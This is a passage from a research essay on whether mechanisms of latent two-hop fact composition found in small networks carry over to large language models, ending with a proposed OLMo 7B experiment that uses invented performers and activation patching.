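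If the loop matters, Astra's success would support the small-model results. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that a small network could compose unexposed facts once its upper layers shared weights with its lower ones. Astra's loop would give it the same advantage, because the model could find a bridge entity late in the first run and still use it to look up a fact stored in an early layer. Subramani leans towards this explanation, but reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and not to recurrence. Comparing versions of Astra with and without the loop could help determine which explanation is right, but only OpenAI could do this.

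Greenblatt's results with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 came before Astra, so a loop in Astra can't explain them.

### Three explanations for the successes

The newer scores could mean that large models learn a general way to compose facts, so the small-model failure disappears at scale. Alternatively, the same limits may apply, but ordinary questions rarely reveal them because pretraining has supplied the exposure that small models need. Or the models may be using shortcuts that the tests didn't remove. These explanations make different predictions about facts a model has only just learned and about entities that rarely appear in text.

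| Explanation | Newly taught facts | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| General composition | Work as well as old facts once the model can recall and represent them | Work if the model knows both facts |
| Exposure in pretraining | Can work in the first hop, but fail in the second without practice | Can work as the source, but mostly fail as the bridge |
| Remaining shortcuts | Fail, because no text has linked source and target | Mostly fail, because the links are weak |

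Existing results on newly taught facts count against general composition, at least in older models. Even GPT-4o performed at chance when both facts were new. Shi found that after ordinary fine-tuning changed only the first fact, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered just 37% of the two-hop questions it could answer before.

However, this figure rose to 81% with Shi's training method, so a model could have a fairly general ability to compose facts and still fail this kind of test because of how it learned the fact in fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Pro and Astra are also much more capable than the models in these experiments, so they could have a general ability to compose facts even if Qwen 2.5 7B does not.

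Shortcuts can't explain some successes, such as the cases in which Balesni and colleagues' models combined an invented fact with a real one. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* adds evidence from the training of OLMo 7B. The model learned both single facts for 110 questions whose source and target it never saw together. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point in training, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. We'd expect this order from composition, though it happened in few cases. Shortcuts may still account for part of a model's score on tests with weaker filters.

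Exposure during pretraining fits the evidence best. It explains why a new fact can sometimes work as the first hop when the second is familiar, why combining two new facts usually fails, and why countries might be easier than years. It is also compatible with success on questions that nobody has asked before. The small networks could answer new combinations as long as each fact had already appeared in the right hop, so a model doesn't need to have seen Tesla linked to radon. It may only need enough practice finding elements from atomic numbers that the text describes indirectly.

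This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. Developers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to check whether "element 86 is radon" often served as a second hop. They may also train models on artificial multi-hop questions. The SOCRATES paper considers this unlikely for the models it tested because they did so badly without a chain of thought, but that argument doesn't apply to models that do well.

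Rare entities could help separate the explanations, but the main tests weren't designed for this. SOCRATES uses well-known facts by design. Subramani's questions include some rarer facts but don't vary the bridge entity's rarity while keeping the rest of the chain the same. The drop from 62% to 20% when "Ulm" was replaced with "Einstein's birthplace" suggests that chain length can matter even when the extra fact is famous.

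### The same score from different mechanisms

Accuracy alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose two models each answer 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. One might find Tesla's age, 86, in its middle layers and use it to look up radon. The other might evaluate several ages and elements in parallel and output the best match, without representing 86 clearly. Only the first would be using something like the small network's two-stage circuit.

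Examining hidden states could distinguish these cases. In Mistral 7B, an older model, the SOCRATES study recovered the bridge from hidden states more often for questions about countries than for questions about years. This is consistent with the model reaching the answer through the bridge, but the study didn't test whether changing the bridge changed the answer. Outside researchers can't run even this weaker test on Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra, because their weights aren't public.

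## What would confirm that a small-model mechanism carries over

Open models allow much stronger tests than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra, because outside researchers can examine their hidden states and train them further. The evidence researchers need depends on whether they want to show that the behaviour, the training conditions or the mechanism carries over. Most of the tools come from research on causal abstraction and on circuits in models of different sizes. The field has no agreed standard for combining these tools, so the criteria below and the thresholds in the final experiment are proposals.

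### Behaviour: predictions that rival accounts don't share

To show transfer of behaviour, researchers need to write down a prediction before they test the large model, and rival accounts must not make the same prediction. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(result if the small-model account is right) / P(result if a rival account is right).

Suppose that under both accounts, a large model has a 90% chance of failing to combine two new facts. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing the failure wouldn't favour either account. Now suppose the chance that new facts will work in the first hop but fail in the second is 80% under the small-model account and 20% under the rival. If the large model shows that pattern, the odds in favour of the small-model account quadruple.

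*Physics of Language Models* describes a large test of small-model predictions about architecture. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu first compared architectures by training models with under 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks. He then trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text.

Some models were transformers and others were linear models, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. The linear models were gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2. Some models also had Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

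| Prediction from models under 100 million parameters | Result at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Held in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, a reduced position encoding helps transformers on texts longer than those in training | Held for the two changes together |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Mostly held |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Held at all three sizes |
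| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Held in trial runs, but with no published results |
| Linear models are worse than transformers at retrieving facts from the prompt | Held at all three sizes |
| Linear models learn multi-hop retrieval more slowly than transformers | Untestable, because most scores were near chance |

Allen-Zhu counts the third prediction as confirmed at every size. The training loss supports this, but the benchmark scores support it only partly. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised Mamba2's average score by 1.2 points, which matches the gain for GLA and exceeds the 0.5-point gain for GDN.

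The last row matters most for two-hop reasoning. Even in the shortest context, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than five points above chance (33.3%) on Allen-Zhu's two-hop test, reaching about 50%. The small-model prediction about multi-hop retrieval may be correct, but scores within five points of chance are too close to rank the architectures.

The benefit of Canon layers was also hard to see in earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, where it was mostly smaller than the variation between random starting points. It became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data. A missing effect in a large model therefore counts against a small-model prediction only if the experiment could have detected it.

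Allen-Zhu's results are good evidence that small synthetic tasks can predict which architecture will do better at much larger scale. They don't show whether composition of stored facts carries over, because his two-hop test puts all the facts in the prompt. Passing or failing it therefore doesn't show whether a model has stored facts in the wrong layer or has second copies of them. He also compares the small and large models only by their scores, which can't show that they share a circuit.

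### Training conditions: the same change in both models

To show that the conditions for composition carry over from a small model to a large one, researchers have to change both models' training data in the same way and find that composition changes in the same way. Allen-Zhu recommends including two-hop examples early in pretraining, so that a model's hidden states begin to adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. A direct test would train two large models that differ only in whether their data include these examples.

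Stored facts that appear in more composed sentences are probably also more famous, so finding that a model composes them better isn't enough to show that exposure is the cause. Researchers can separate exposure from fame by choosing at random which facts to expose in the second hop of composed sentences, then training a second copy of the model with the exposed and unexposed facts swapped. If a fact works in the second hop only in the copy trained on it in that position, exposure is very likely the cause.

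The order in which abilities appear provides another test. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model (14 to 410 million parameters) and nine copies of each with different random starting points. The heads emerged after about two billion tokens in all four sizes, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Two-hop reasoning may not develop so regularly, but small networks suggest that models should first handle new combinations of exposed facts, then unexposed facts in the first hop.

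### Mechanism: the same interventions with the same effects

The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the algorithm and the network as systems of causes and effects. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. For the Imagine question, the algorithm could be

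b = performer(x)

answer = spouse(b).

Researchers first have to say where the network represents b, for example in the hidden state at the song title after layer 12. If they set b to its value for "Heartbreak Hotel", the algorithm outputs "Priscilla Presley", and patching in the corresponding hidden state should give the same answer in the network. This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention, and its accuracy is

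(swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps).

This measure is stricter than the one Wang, Yue and colleagues used for their small network, which counted any change in the answer. It also allows partial matches, since an algorithm can describe a network well but imperfectly.

But two networks could both match these two lines and still fail for different reasons. The small network's mechanism makes a more specific claim, which is that the second lookup uses a table containing only the facts that served as second hops in training:

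b = first_table(x)

answer = exposed_second_table(b).

A large model has to match this version before we can say the small network's mechanism has carried over. Tang and colleagues were even more specific about the circuit they found for functions defined in the prompt. They wrote it as pseudocode and named the attention heads responsible for each stage, so it is clear what to look for in another model.

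### Which parts of a circuit should match?

Researchers also have to find the circuits in both models by the same procedure, or they may keep searching the large model until they find a circuit that resembles the small model's. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an automated method to estimate how much each connection between components mattered for a task, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

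In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models of very different sizes tended to use the same algorithm and the same types of attention head. However, which heads did each job could change during training, and larger models used more components.

This suggests matching components by what they do and how they connect rather than by their exact location. Trott lists function, connections and location as separate kinds of correspondence, and found that the position of the heads he studied varied considerably, even between copies of one model. For two-hop reasoning, both models should have components that retrieve the bridge entity and pass it to components that look up the second fact, but these don't have to be in the same layers in both models.

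Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models without first describing their algorithms. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They check whether each model's hidden states are closer to those of its own altered copy or those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own copy is always closer and 1 if the two are equally likely to be closer.

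On the John and Mary task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families even though both can do the task, so a mechanism may not carry over even when the behaviour does.

The scores within each family are encouraging, because Pythia 160M matched Pythia 2.8B. But Pythia models share their training data, unlike a toy network and a pretrained model. The method also requires researchers to know which components lie outside each circuit, so they still have to find the large model's circuit first. The John and Mary task gives the answer in the prompt and is easy for small models, so these results are only weak evidence about composing stored facts.

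### Patches that work on any model

Replacing a whole hidden state can transfer more than the bridge entity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations (2023)* introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in a hidden state correspond to a variable in the algorithm. Researchers can then swap only those directions, even if spread over many neurons.

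The danger is that the method itself can learn to produce the right answers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the John and Mary task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

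Requiring the mapping to be linear avoids this result, but it could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Researchers should therefore choose the type of mapping in advance, fit it on some entities and test it on others. They should also apply the same procedure to an untrained network and to the pretrained model before it learns the new facts. If the patches still produce those facts in either case, the answers come from the mapping rather than the model.

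### One experiment for all four exposure cases

Suppose researchers use OLMo 7B because they can search its public training data to check that their invented names don't appear there. They invent 500 performers and give each one 20 songs and 20 attributes, such as a birth town, a teacher and a manager. Each attribute has 100 equally common answers, so a random guess is right 1% of the time.

For each performer, the researchers expose 16 songs and 16 attributes and leave four of each unexposed. They choose the attributes separately for each performer, so the model practises every relation as a second hop. They leave 20% unexposed because when half of all facts were unexposed, Ye and colleagues' network couldn't use those facts even in the first hop.

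The training text states all 20,000 single facts in separate documents and in varied wording. It also contains composed sentences such as "The performer of Paper Harbour was born in Velm", which leave out the performer's name. Each exposed song appears in these sentences with 12 of the 16 exposed attributes. This gives 96,000 composed facts, or 4.8 for each single fact, above the minimum of about 3.6 that Abramov and colleagues estimated. Unexposed facts get extra single-fact sentences so that they appear as often as the others.

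The combinations left out of training provide these test questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Test questions per performer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 64 |
| Unexposed | Exposed | 64 |
| Exposed | Unexposed | 64 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | 16 |

The researchers should update all the model's weights and mix the new text with ordinary text to limit forgetting. Lighter training may be too weak. Karmim and colleagues added two-hop questions only during fine-tuning, using LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights. Accuracy reached 8% for the group of people those questions covered and stayed at chance for the other group. Allen-Zhu likewise argues that teaching a model a new skill after pretraining can take about as much training as pretraining did.

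Before training OLMo, the researchers train an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the same new sentences and publish its results. They do this because the small network might not show the usual pattern with English sentences. Venuto and Venuto found that showing single facts in a second position helped a network compose unexposed facts, and ordinary wording also varies the position of facts. If the small network can use unexposed second facts in this test, its results no longer predict that the large model will fail.

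The researchers then train three copies of OLMo from different random seeds, as Balesni and colleagues did for each of their settings, and three more with the exposed and unexposed attributes partly swapped. They count a question only if the model can state both facts and reach the answer with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought requirement excludes failures that would be weak evidence about latent reasoning. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, small networks failed even with a chain of thought when the first entity had never appeared in a two-hop training question.

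### Patching the invented performers

For patching, the researchers use prompts such as "Think of the performer of Paper Harbour. This person was born in". The second relation comes after the song title, so the state at the title can't already contain the answer to this question. They replace that state with one saved at the title of another performer's song. The patch succeeds only if the model then names the other performer's birth town.

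The most informative comparison is between patches where the other performer's birth town was exposed as a second hop and patches where it wasn't. Both insert the same kind of state, from an exposed song, so any difference in success should come from the second lookup.

The researchers choose the layer using 50 performers and test the patch on the remaining 450, because searching for the best layer on each question would count too many lucky successes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that the most useful layer in its small network stopped changing after the early memorisation stage, so a single fixed layer is a reasonable starting point. The researchers also insert random noise to check that the model needs the state they are replacing.

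### What each view predicts

The thresholds below are illustrative, and the researchers should adjust them to the small network's results before training OLMo. The strongest rival hypothesis, "Neither carries over", is that pretraining gives large models a general ability to look up facts from hidden states.

| Test | Mechanism carries over | Only conditions carry over | Neither carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
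| Both facts exposed | Above 60% | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| Only first fact unexposed | Above 40% | Above 40% | Above 40% |
| Only second fact unexposed | Below 5% | Below 5% | Above 40% |
| Both facts unexposed | Below 5% | Below 5% | Above 20% |
| Patch to an exposed attribute | Above 50% | Below 10% | Above 50% |
| Patch to an unexposed attribute | Below 5% | Below 10% | Above 50% |

High accuracy on unexposed second facts would be evidence against both the mechanism view and the conditions view, provided the small network failed on the same questions. Memorised links couldn't explain the success, because no training text would have linked those songs to those answers. It would also be evidence against the conditions view if swapping the exposed attributes made no difference, because the failures would then depend on the facts themselves.

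If accuracy on unexposed second facts stayed near chance and followed the swap, the strongest rival view would be wrong. The patches would then help decide between the other two views. If they worked for exposed attributes and failed for unexposed ones, as in the small network, the view that only the training conditions had carried over would be hard to defend. If they failed for both kinds, the large model would probably be using another mechanism, such as a direct mapping from songs to answers.

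But a failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have patched the wrong place. If inserting noise there doesn't reduce accuracy either, the model doesn't depend on that state and they should look elsewhere. If noise destroys accuracy but a new performer's state never redirects the answer, the case against the two-stage circuit is much stronger.

Some outcomes wouldn't settle the question. If the model did badly even with both facts exposed, the experiment would have the same problem as Allen-Zhu's two-hop test. An accuracy of 20% on unexposed second facts would fit none of the three views as stated, and might mean that pretraining gives models only a partial ability to look up facts from hidden states. If the model also failed on unexposed facts in the first hop, exposure would still matter, but the results wouldn't show the difference between hops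 that sets the small-model prediction apart.

Even a clear success would apply only to facts that OLMo learned after its original pretraining. To test facts learned during pretraining, researchers would have to add the invented performers to the data and train a model from scratch. Allen-Zhu estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000. A 1.3-billion-parameter model takes roughly a sixth of the computing time, so a well-funded academic group should be able to afford a first version of this test.
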